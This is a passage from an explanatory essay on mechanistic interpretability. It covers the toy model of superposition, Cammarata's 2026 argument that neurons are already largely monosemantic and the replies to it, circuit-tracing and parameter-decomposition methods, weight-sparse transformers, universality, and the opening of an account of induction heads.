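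The network switches abruptly from one arrangement to another. When Elhage and colleagues made one of the five features rarer, the pentagon stretched and then collapsed into two pairs of opposite directions, and the network dropped the rare feature. In a larger experiment, they gave 400 equally important features to a network with 30 dimensions. Over a wide range of sparsity, the network again arranged features in opposite pairs, two to each dimension.

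### When sharing a dimension pays

The opposite pair is also the smallest case of superposition, and it is simple enough to work out by hand. Two equally important features share one dimension, the first in direction +1 and the second in direction −1, so h = x₁ − x₂. With b = 0, the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

If only the first feature is active, at strength 0.8, the outputs are 0.8 and 0, which is correct. If the second is also active, at strength 0.3, then h = 0.5 and the outputs are 0.5 and 0. Both are off by 0.3, the smaller of the two strengths. The squared error is therefore 2·min(x₁, x₂)² when both features are active, and zero otherwise.

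Let each feature be active independently with probability p, with a strength uniform between 0 and 1. Both are active with probability p². The smaller of two such strengths has the probability density 2(1 − t), so its average square is

∫₀¹ 2t²(1 − t) dt = 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6

and the expected error of sharing is p² × 2 × 1/6 = p²/3.

The alternative is to give the first feature the whole dimension and drop the second. The network then recovers the first feature exactly. For the second, it can do no better than to output the mean, p/2, every time. The expected error is the variance of x₂, which is its mean square, p/3, minus the square of its mean, p²/4. Sharing wins when

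p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4

Dividing by p and collecting terms gives 7p/12 < 1/3, or p < 4/7.

| p | Error with sharing | Error with one feature dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0033 | 0.0308 |
| 4/7 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.083 |

At p = 0.1, sharing reduces the error about ninefold, because the features collide in only 1% of inputs. At p = 1 they always collide, and sharing gives four times the error. The comparison slightly favors the alternative, because only it uses the constant b. If sharing also uses its best constant, with the directions still at +1 and −1, the crossover rises to about p = 0.63. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on this two-feature problem and varied how rare and how important the features were. They found sharp boundaries between the solutions, much as their formulas predicted.

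To see whether networks could compute with features as well as store them, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. Two neurons can do this exactly for one feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so 100 features would need 200. When the features were rare enough, the networks computed absolute values for more features than they had neurons, with some errors. Many of the neurons had one primary feature with a large weight and one or more secondary features with smaller weights. Such a neuron seems to represent only its primary feature if one examines only its strongest activations.

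These experiments show that ordinary training can produce superposition. But the experimenters gave the network more features than dimensions, and the loss penalized it for every feature it failed to recover. A network that classifies photographs faces no such penalty, and it might do just as well with one neuron for cars in general as with fifty overlapping directions for different kinds of car. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They expected superposition to occur in real networks too, but were much less sure that features would form pentagons there.

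The best reason given for expecting superposition in language models is that many features of language are rare. A model can store information about a person whose name makes up less than a millionth of its training text. Features this rare almost never occur together, so they can share dimensions with little interference.

### Cammarata's second look at InceptionV1

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had helped introduce superposition, withdrew the examples that had made it convincing. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

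The car circuit is a case of superposition only if some later neuron recovers the car from the combination of "dog" neurons. Cammarata says that none does. It was the only circuit of this kind that he and Chris Olah ever showed, and he knows of no other published example. His alternative explanation, reported by 高 (2026) for the Chinese technology site Leiphone in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, is that the supposed dog neurons respond to anything symmetrical that faces the camera, including the front of a car. He says they looked like dog neurons because the training photographs contain many more dogs than cars, so feature visualization tended to produce dogs.

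Cammarata found a similar explanation for 4e:55. Using better visualizations, and looking at what suppresses the neuron as well as what excites it, he concluded that it detects a V shape. Pointed fox faces, flames and jets of water also excite it, and round shapes suppress it. *Zoom In* had ruled out this kind of shared feature. The V shape explains the cat faces and car fronts well, but the cat legs on the original list less obviously.

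Researchers could interpret almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, the worst layer in the network. Cammarata blames the architecture. He trained a more modern vision network, ConvNeXt, which DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026) describes as similar in size and trained on the same data. Like a transformer, ConvNeXt has residual connections, so each layer adds to earlier results. In its last layer, 99 to 100% of neurons were easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small versions had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars, while the large ones had separate neurons for many kinds of car.

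Cammarata also tried to force superposition by cutting one early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. According to 高, all ten neurons were interpretable, and one covered curves and rings that ten separate curve detectors had previously handled.

These results are strong evidence that a shortage of neurons doesn't automatically lead to arbitrary mixtures. They are weaker evidence against the toy model, because it predicts sharing only for rare features, and curves are common in photographs. Elhage and colleagues also found that when their networks had no room to represent features separately, they merged those that tended to occur together. And InceptionV1 sorts pictures into only a thousand categories, far fewer than the people, places and phrases that a language model has to distinguish.

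Older evidence on the other side comes from *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), which applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers and split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner features. But 高 reports that the features from Cammarata's autoencoders responded to a range of things several times broader than the original neurons did.

### Recursive generalization

Cammarata proposes what he calls recursive generalization to explain why so many neurons look like arbitrary mixtures if they aren't. A neuron starts by detecting one thing, then extends to something related, and then to something related to that. In a language model, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only its responses to "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the neuron polysemantic.

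A long enough chain of associations can connect almost anything, so the idea is convincing only if researchers can observe the steps as they happen. Cammarata did this by retraining the original InceptionV1 design and following the least interpretable neurons he could find. He saw them start responding to features similar to those they already detected. A chain reconstructed from a finished network is weaker evidence, because the neuron may have acquired its responses in a different order.

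The difference from superposition is also smaller than it first appears. Cammarata describes superposition as a knot that the network could have tied in many equally good ways, so the things a neuron groups together reveal almost nothing. This fits a toy model with independent features. But superposition doesn't have to be random. When Elhage and colleagues made some features likely to occur together and others unlikely to, these relations strongly influenced which features shared a dimension. The more important difference is that in superposition, later layers recover each thing separately, whereas a neuron that has generalized responds to them as versions of the same thing.

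### What counts as one job

For language models, Cammarata's main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

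He contrasts these numbers with two from 2023. The median neuron in the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied scored 0 out of a possible 14 for interpretability. In a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, GPT-4 wrote explanations for the neurons of the much older GPT-2, and only about 1.7% of those neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. DeepTech深科技 points out that the rise from 1.7% to 90% does not measure progress, because the models, tools and standards are all different.

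Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% depends on his thresholds, including how weak an activation can be and still count. Qwen's neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages, steam engines and the technology of the period. Counting those responses gives the neuron more functions, though he considers them related. When he counts only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons in his small samples are not arbitrary mixtures.

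This choice matters because the toy model also produces neurons with one strong primary feature and weaker secondary ones. Both sides would therefore expect strong activations to be clean. They disagree about the weak activations, which a high threshold excludes.

The number of jobs a neuron has also depends on what counts as one job. A researcher has to decide, for instance, whether detecting similar idioms in two languages is one job or two. Tools can sometimes make a neuron appear to have more jobs than it does. The Titanic neuron seemed to have unrelated jobs until Cammarata noticed that it often detected that the next word would be "boat". His tool did not reveal this because it analyzed only earlier words.

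Counting poles instead of neurons can also hide superposition. In the worked example above, one feature used the positive side of a dimension and another used the negative side. Each pole represents only one feature, so an audit by poles would not detect superposition in that dimension, even though it is the simplest possible case. The audit can show that a pole has a clear meaning, but it can't show that a neuron has only one meaning.

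Cammarata doesn't put much weight on the score, and says he included a rough number because early reviewers felt lost without one. Predictions are a better test. In an experiment DeepTech深科技 describes, one AI agent wrote explanations for 200 randomly chosen neurons, and another, which had no access to the neurons, used the explanations to write new texts. For the explanations the team could evaluate, 76% of the texts that should have strongly activated the neuron did. The agent also wrote texts with a similar meaning that should not have activated it, and 11% of these did.

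His colleagues followed in November with a more technical study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They grouped each neuron's activations by the neurons that cause them and the neurons that use them. Most neurons had a single group, or one that mattered far more than the others. Given a written description of a neuron, a language model could distinguish text that activates it from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is an easier test than the one with similar meanings. The team also switched neurons off and replaced their strong activations with ones simulated from the descriptions, which repaired 73% of the damage that such a simulation could repair. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

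### Inputs, outputs and the residual stream

Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, went back to neurons before Goodfire did. In November 2025, they found that about 100 neurons were enough to control how a language model matched verbs to their subjects. For questions that required the model to identify a city's state and then that state's capital, they found small sets of neurons for the separate steps and could change the answer by adjusting them.

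Another approach considers what a neuron adds to the model's computation as well as what activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026) took this approach in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written as part of a fellowship at Anthropic. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. The neuron is polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but it has a single function in both cases, which is to make the model more likely to output "John".

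A neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation, so if two unrelated features shared a neuron, it would tend to add something for both whenever either was present. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that changing a single fact usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons mostly represent related concepts. These results are the most direct evidence so far against arbitrary mixtures in a language model's neurons, because they don't depend on how broadly a researcher defines a single kind of input.

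None of this rules out superposition in the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. The relative sizes of the two support her claim about the residual stream. A typical transformer layer has several times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and every layer writes to the same stream. If most neurons represent features of their own, as Cammarata believes, there are far more features than dimensions, and their directions have to overlap.

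Researchers have often missed this possibility because they treat superposition and polysemantic neurons as the same thing. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three ways to have polysemantic neurons without superposition, and the easiest to see is a rotation. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, one along (1, 1) and the other along (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, but there is no superposition because the layer has as many dimensions as features and the features are at right angles. Superposition can also occur without polysemantic neurons, as when neurons that each respond to a single feature write to a residual stream that holds more features than it has dimensions.

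### The sceptics

Several researchers think Cammarata has overstated his case. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarizes reactions that MIT Technology Review collected. Chris Potts of Stanford said the essay is little more than a hunch and does not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which works on mathematical approaches to explaining networks, said researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

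Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90%. A label such as "Titanic" indicates roughly when a neuron is active, but not how active it will be on a given input or what the model will do when thousands of others are active at the same time. Potts's objection has weakened since October because the studies by Tigges and colleagues and by Shone and Dunlap have added measurements that the essay lacked.

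The number of neurons is also a problem. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied and found that the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same increase in 23 models and measured how many neurons each needed per token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Someone who wants to explain a single prediction of a large model therefore has a great many neurons to read, though this doesn't show that the neurons are unclear.

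The model that Tigges and colleagues chose may also have favoured their result. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few groups of neurons, called experts. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues predicted that such models would have less superposition, because they can have more neurons for the same amount of computation. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked selective largely because the tokens had been sorted before they reached the experts. Cammarata, however, reports that ordinary and mixture-of-experts models look roughly similar.

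### A model that researchers now have to argue for

Until 2026, researchers could mostly take superposition for granted. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues write that "ample evidence" supports it, and Cammarata says the original examples convinced much of the field, himself included. Those examples were one circuit and a few neurons in InceptionV1, a network from 2014, and Cammarata, who co-authored the work, no longer believes them. The toy model still stands as a result about toy networks, but it shows only that superposition can happen. Researchers had used the InceptionV1 examples as evidence that it happens in practice.

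Superposition now clearly fails one of the four questions put to each of Kuhn's components, the one about argument. Belief in atoms failed it too, and nineteenth-century chemistry still functioned well enough, but chemists on both sides worked on the same problems with the same tools. Researchers who believe that neurons mix several features have to train a dictionary first, and will regard feature absorption and splitting as urgent puzzles, while those who agree with Cammarata can start with the neurons and may see the same puzzles as faults of an unnecessary tool. In this respect the dispute is more like the one between the early schools of electricity.

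Both sides describe the dispute in Kuhn's terms. Cammarata wants "rapid normal science on the network itself", while Tigges and colleagues complain that researchers who use dictionaries must transform a model before normal science can begin. An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon welcomed the essay, according to 高, as a chance to turn alignment itself into normal science.

The split is not as deep as the one among the electricians, because both sides accept the formula for an activation as a sum of directions. Each neuron adds a fixed direction to the residual stream, multiplied by a strength that depends on the input, as the formula describes. The two sides disagree over whether researchers can read those directions from the network's own weights or have to learn them with a second network. The split does not follow laboratory lines, since Anthropic did much to develop sparse dictionaries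 and its fellows have now produced some of the best evidence for neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap compare the two approaches on the same tasks. Neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, but they usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

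## Networks as circuits, and rival accounts of the basic unit

Both sides in the dispute over superposition accept a larger picture, in which a network consists of parts with recognizable jobs and its weights connect those parts into bigger computations. This is the field's guiding model. Olah and colleagues set it out in *Zoom In* as three claims:

1. Features are the fundamental units of neural networks, and they correspond to directions.
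2. Weights connect features into circuits. A circuit is a set of features together with the weighted connections between them.
3. Analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks.

Olah and colleagues modelled the list on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Schwann was right that the cell is the basic unit of living things, but wrong that cells form as crystals do. Olah and colleagues thought a strong claim was worth stating even if it might prove wrong, as Schwann's claim about cell formation did. They meant their claims partly as descriptions of networks and partly as advice about how to study them.

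They also hoped to do for networks what the microscope did for biology. It is hard to say anything reliably true about a whole network, but a claim about a small circuit is falsifiable. Someone who understands the circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) draw a second analogy in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, comparing their work to that of a programmer who turns a compiled program back into readable source code. This sets a higher standard than the analogy with biology. Biologists are used to organs with several functions and rules with exceptions, while a programmer can hope to recover everything because a person wrote the original code. A neural network's computations are learned in training rather than written by a person, so there may be nothing as tidy to recover.

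### The circuit picture for transformers

*Zoom In* was about image-recognition networks, in which each layer mostly feeds the next. Transformers are harder to describe as circuits because of the residual stream and the attention heads. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues rewrote the transformer's mathematics in an equivalent form that makes the connections visible.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" treats the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing. Each layer reads from it through one matrix of weights and writes to it through another. Multiplying the output matrix of an early layer by the input matrix of a later one gives "virtual weights", which describe how strongly the later layer reads what the earlier one wrote, even if many layers lie between them.

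Neurons in different layers communicate through a residual stream that has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons. If each layer has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, then at the midpoint of a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and so do the later layers. The researchers saw hints that some neurons and attention heads free up space in the stream by reading information and writing back its negative.

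An attention head does two separate things. Its output at token i is

hᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

where xⱼ is the residual stream at token j and Aᵢⱼ is the share of attention that token i pays to token j. These shares come from the scores xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ, which the model converts into positive numbers that add up to 1. The matrices W_Q and W_K therefore decide where the head looks, and researchers call this part the QK circuit. W_V and W_O decide what it copies from there, and this part is the OV circuit. Someone can run the model once to record the attention shares, then hold them fixed and study the copying alone.

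One-layer models make a kind of mistake that shows the split between QK and OV circuits is real. Suppose a head lets such a model complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit makes "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its OV circuit makes "keep" raise the probability of "mind" and "bay". But the OV circuit's effect doesn't depend on which word is attending, so the head must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors when they read the weights of their one-layer models.

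These models had attention heads but left out the blocks of neurons, which the team had found much harder to understand. Even so, each head's OV circuit has about 2.5 billion entries when written out in full, because the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. The researchers felt they understood a one-layer model the way someone understands a large database. Nothing about its algorithm was mysterious to them, but it contained far too much for one person to keep in mind.

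### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, developed at Anthropic, that includes the blocks of neurons by replacing them with something easier to read. The method produces a diagram called an attribution graph for one prompt at a time.

The replacement is a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but instead of rebuilding its own input it predicts what the blocks of neurons will output. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one:

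aˡ = JumpReLU(W_enc xˡ)

ŷˡ = W_dec(1→l) a¹ + … + W_dec(l→l) aˡ

Here xˡ is the residual stream at layer l, aˡ is the list of feature strengths, and ŷˡ is the predicted output of the neurons. JumpReLU sets every strength below a threshold to zero. The largest version for an 18-layer model had 10 million features. When it replaced the neurons, the model's most likely next token stayed the same on about half of the test prompts. The team tested only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, to exclude trivial cases.

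Half is too low for explaining a particular answer, so the researchers correct the replacement for the specific prompt. They add error terms, which supply whatever the transcoder missed at each layer and token, and hold the attention shares at their original values. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original, but only because they built it to do so. It could still reach that output by a different route.

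With attention fixed, a feature s of strength aₛ contributes aₛw to the input of a later feature t, where w is the total weight along all direct paths from s to t. The total input of t is the sum of the contributions from all earlier features, tokens and error terms. The graph has a node for each feature, token, error term and likely output, and an arrow for each contribution.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A pruning algorithm keeps the nodes that most influence the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold, and the pruned graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour. For one prompt about an acronym, light pruning left 236 nodes and the default setting left 55. Researchers then group related features by hand.

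In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. They asked it to complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate others that push the model towards naming a capital. The Texas features and the features for naming a capital then feed into features that promote "Austin". Another path leads from Dallas to Austin without passing through Texas.

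The graph describes the replacement model, so the team tested it on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When the team suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step. The changes in output are stronger evidence than the changes in other features, because the procedure holds some layers at their altered values and so guarantees some of the agreement with the graph.

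Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even these cover only a small fraction of what the model computes.

One reason for the failures is that the method holds attention fixed. Haiku correctly answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer to features that respond to text after "(B)", but it did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year, because that happened through attention. In another case, the model refused a scrambled request for malicious software, but the team could not trace why because almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term.

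Ameisen and colleagues also found that when they made the same change in the replacement and the original, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged more and more in the layers after that. Labels can be wrong too. In a study of addition, the team could check each feature against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and found that they had mislabelled several. For example, they had taken a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 to be a feature for any sum that ends in 5. Nobody can check features for refusal or deception this exhaustively.

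### Taking the weights apart

A transcoder computes a different kind of function from the neurons it imitates, so it could match their outputs perfectly and still work differently inside. Parameter decomposition is meant to avoid this by dividing up the network's own weights. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) proposed that the components should be faithful, in the sense that they add up to the original weights; minimal, so that each input needs as few of them as possible; and simple, so that they involve no more of the network's machinery than necessary.

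Adding up to the right weights is far from enough. Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs that passes its input on unchanged. Its weight matrix is the identity matrix I, and there are many ways to split it, including these two:

I = (1, 0)(1, 0)ᵀ + (0, 1)(0, 1)ᵀ

I = ½(1, 1)(1, 1)ᵀ + ½(1, −1)(1, −1)ᵀ

Each term has the form uvᵀ, which reads the input along the direction v and writes the result along u. If every input has only one nonzero number, as in (2, 0) or (0, 3), the first split needs one component per input, while the second needs both. For (2, 0), the second split's components write (1, 1) and (1, −1), which add up to (2, 0). The first split is therefore better by the minimality criterion, but only because of the inputs the network receives.

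A set of components can also satisfy the minimality condition perfectly while having no relation to how the network works. Someone could invent a lookup table, with a separate component designed to produce the right output for each training example, and declare all the other components unnecessary for that example.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, close this loophole with a stricter condition. Components that an input does not need must be removable in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output. The lookup table fails this condition because leaving in the components for other examples would change the output. Training uses an adversarial search to find the combination of removals that changes the output most, and adjusts the components until the output withstands it.

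The team applied this method, called VPD, to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. VPD produced about 10,000 active components, of which 205 were needed for an average token. The table shows how well the model predicted text with different sets of components running. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it predicted text equally well.

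| Components running | Prediction loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components | 2.72 | 82% |
| Necessary ones, plus random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
| Necessary ones only | 2.94 | 12% |

Most of a language model's training goes into the last small improvements in loss, so even a rise from 2.71 to 2.94 matters. The supposedly unnecessary components therefore contain much of what the model learned late in training.

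The components also fail under adversarial search. After 20 steps, the search had made the model's predictions diverge from the original by 0.83, on a scale where 0 means identical. After 320 steps, the divergence was 40. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete resistance is desirable, because the search can combine many tiny effects that never matter in practice, but they say they don't know how much resistance is enough.

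VPD has two advantages over transcoders. When the team allowed it eight times as many components, the number it used stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while transcoders kept splitting their features to fill the available space. VPD can also decompose attention. Like many language models, this one had a head that attended mainly to the previous token, but the pair of components responsible for attending to recent tokens extended over several heads. Removing the interaction between them destroyed this behaviour in all of those heads. A single head may therefore be the wrong unit for a circuit, even though it is mathematically convenient.

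Two papers try to make the approach practical for larger models. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) reduces the computation by looking only for the components that process a chosen set of data. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, learn features and weight components together, so that each component either reads or writes one feature. They tested their method on single weight matrices from models with up to 8 billion parameters. They gave a language model five text examples, four of which activated the same component, and asked it to pick the odd one out. For the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2, it succeeded 62% of the time with their components and 20% of the time with VPD's, which is no better than guessing.

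This is a serious result against VPD on larger models, but the newer method achieves it without requiring that components survive independent removal. Cao and colleagues left out that condition because it had mixed or negative effects on their results. That condition was the main reason to believe that VPD's components were the network's own mechanisms rather than a convenient summary.

### Networks trained to have small circuits

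Researchers at OpenAI trained networks to have simpler connections from the start, instead of trying to untangle an ordinary network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most of the weights to be zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models, so each neuron could connect to only a few others.

They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it, with everything outside the circuit held at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task.

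The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections, few enough to draw in full. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to select which position to attend to and copies the value of the second. Elhage and colleagues had already described this division between QK and OV circuits.

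Other tasks were messier. In the circuit for tracking whether a Python variable holds text or a set, the attention channels had 100 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues doubted that anyone could have found the circuit without knowing the task in advance. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* reports a broader test of whether a short description could predict when a given weight matters anywhere in the training data. This worked for 5 to 9% of the weights in two ordinary models and 17 to 35% of the non-zero weights in two sparse ones, leaving most weights unexplained even in the sparse models.

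Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Making a model of a given size sparser shrinks its circuits but also makes it less capable. Larger models can be more capable and have smaller circuits, but the OpenAI team struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) calls the project "a very ambitious bet".

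Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to build a leading model this way. They hope to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones. To try this, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to output the other type. A second attempt on a different task had a weaker effect.

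### Real parts or a useful picture

Kuhn's models range from helpful analogies to beliefs about what exists, and researchers use the circuit picture in both ways. Lindsey and colleagues hypothesize that features are the basic units of computation, but they warn against taking the comparison with cells literally, because features, unlike cells, are not well defined. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, an earlier version of VPD from 2025, defines components that meet the three conditions as the network's mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues more cautiously call such components strong candidates for the "ground truth" mechanisms, and add in a footnote that this requires accepting that such mechanisms exist in realistic networks at all.

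The difference matters when two methods disagree. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" and traced its answer twice. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contained a seven-step chain of features for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to features in the first layer. For someone who wants only a useful picture, the shorter graph is better. Ameisen and colleagues value its readability, but they also say it is unfaithful if the original model repeats the step in layer after layer. That objection makes sense only if there is a fact about which mechanism the model uses, so they seem to be realists about the mechanism while treating their own graphs as approximations.

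By contrast, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest a practical test, in which a decomposition is robust enough if it withstands the changes researchers would actually want to make to a model. Two different decompositions could both pass this test.

Gao and colleagues have less need to choose, since the circuits in their sparse models consist of the network's actual weights. They object to other methods on realist grounds, arguing that the circuits these methods find may partly reflect the researchers' chosen abstractions. But they concede that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture. If so, the circuit account would fail for the models that matter most.

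The general picture of networks as circuits does well on the four questions for a Kuhnian component. These researchers work with it without arguing for it, and it gives them the puzzles of finding the parts, tracing the connections and predicting what an edit will do. More than one laboratory uses it. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe a joint project in which people from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind replicated and extended the work on attribution graphs.

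It does worse at deciding what counts as a solution, because that depends on the unit. Researchers who use transcoders and those who use weight components don't yet share a measure of the kind chemists had in combining weights while they argued about atoms. Bushnaq and colleagues had to count active parts in three ways to compare the two methods. VPD, the weight-component method, led on all three counts with each method's usual training, but the lead disappeared when the training objectives matched.

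The rival units may be more closely related than they look. Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is mathematically a special case of their kind of parameter decomposition. Their method also recovered the main steps of a circuit that other researchers found in 2022 by studying whole attention heads. When methods that start from different units find the same circuit, that is some of the best evidence that the circuit is real, although here the team knew which circuit to look for.

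### Whether features and circuits recur

Olah and colleagues called their evidence for the third claim, universality, anecdotal. They had found detectors for curves and for boundaries between fine and coarse texture in four families of image-recognition networks, and in networks trained on a different collection of photographs. They knew that similar activations in two networks would not prove universality, because different features, such as a detector for fur and a detector for dogs, can respond to many of the same pictures. A proper test would identify the same features in several layers of many models and then check whether the same weights connect them.

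Evidence has grown that features recur across models. The dictionary entry for Arabic script and the circle of weekdays each appeared in two separately trained models. But these are selected examples, and the dictionaries that Peng and colleagues trained on different kinds of text overlapped only partly.

There is less evidence about whole circuits. Ameisen and colleagues found the same structure for addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku and in their much smaller 18-layer model. Some features track the approximate size of the sum, others track its last digit, and the model combines the two. Other researchers had reached broadly similar conclusions by studying neurons. Still, the same team examined both models with the same tool, and a network may have few good ways to do arithmetic.

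A test on the sparse models was more demanding because it began with a prediction. One of these models counts nested brackets in a list by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that they count brackets in a similar way, though different circuits can share a weakness.

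Olah and colleagues wanted researchers to compare the weights of matching circuits across many models, but none of these studies does so. They thought that research on circuits could continue without universality, but in a different form. If universality holds, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features. If it mostly fails, they would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that these stop changing every year.

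The plan to learn about leading models from sparse ones depends on universality even more directly, because it assumes that both kinds contain the same circuits. Much of the value of a solved circuit as an exemplar in Kuhn's sense also depends on universality. If circuits don't recur, a researcher who has worked through one can still reuse the methods on another network but can't assume the same solution applies there.

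## Three circuit analyses that serve as exemplars

Students of mechanics start with the inclined plane and the pendulum. Apart from the toy model of superposition, the nearest equivalents in mechanistic interpretability are three circuits that researchers worked out in 2022 and 2023. The analyses explain how transformers continue a repeated pattern, how a tiny transformer adds numbers on a circle, and how an early language model decides which of two people received a drink. In their survey *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) call circuit discovery the field's leading task, so solved circuits are the natural place to look for exemplars.

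All three analyses concern small networks or narrow tasks. They can still serve as exemplars in Kuhn's sense, as the inclined plane does in physics, if they help researchers find new puzzles, choose ways to approach them and judge solutions.

### Induction heads

Language models usually predict the 500th token of a text better than the 50th because they have more earlier text to use. This improvement is one meaning of in-context learning. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) asked what mechanism produces it in the Anthropic study *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They suspected a circuit that Elhage and colleagues had found a few months earlier in two-layer, attention-only transformers.

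Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again, and treat each word as one token. The circuit uses two attention heads in different layers:

1. A previous-token head copies information about each token to the token after it. The residual stream at "Dursley" now records that "Mrs" came just before.
2. At the second "Mrs", an induction head compares the current token with these records. The match is at "Dursley", so the head attends there.
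3. The induction head copies "Dursley" forward, which raises its score as the next token.

The induction head's QK circuit finds the match, and its OV circuit does the copying. This circuit needs at least two layers, because a head can't read the output of another head in the same layer.

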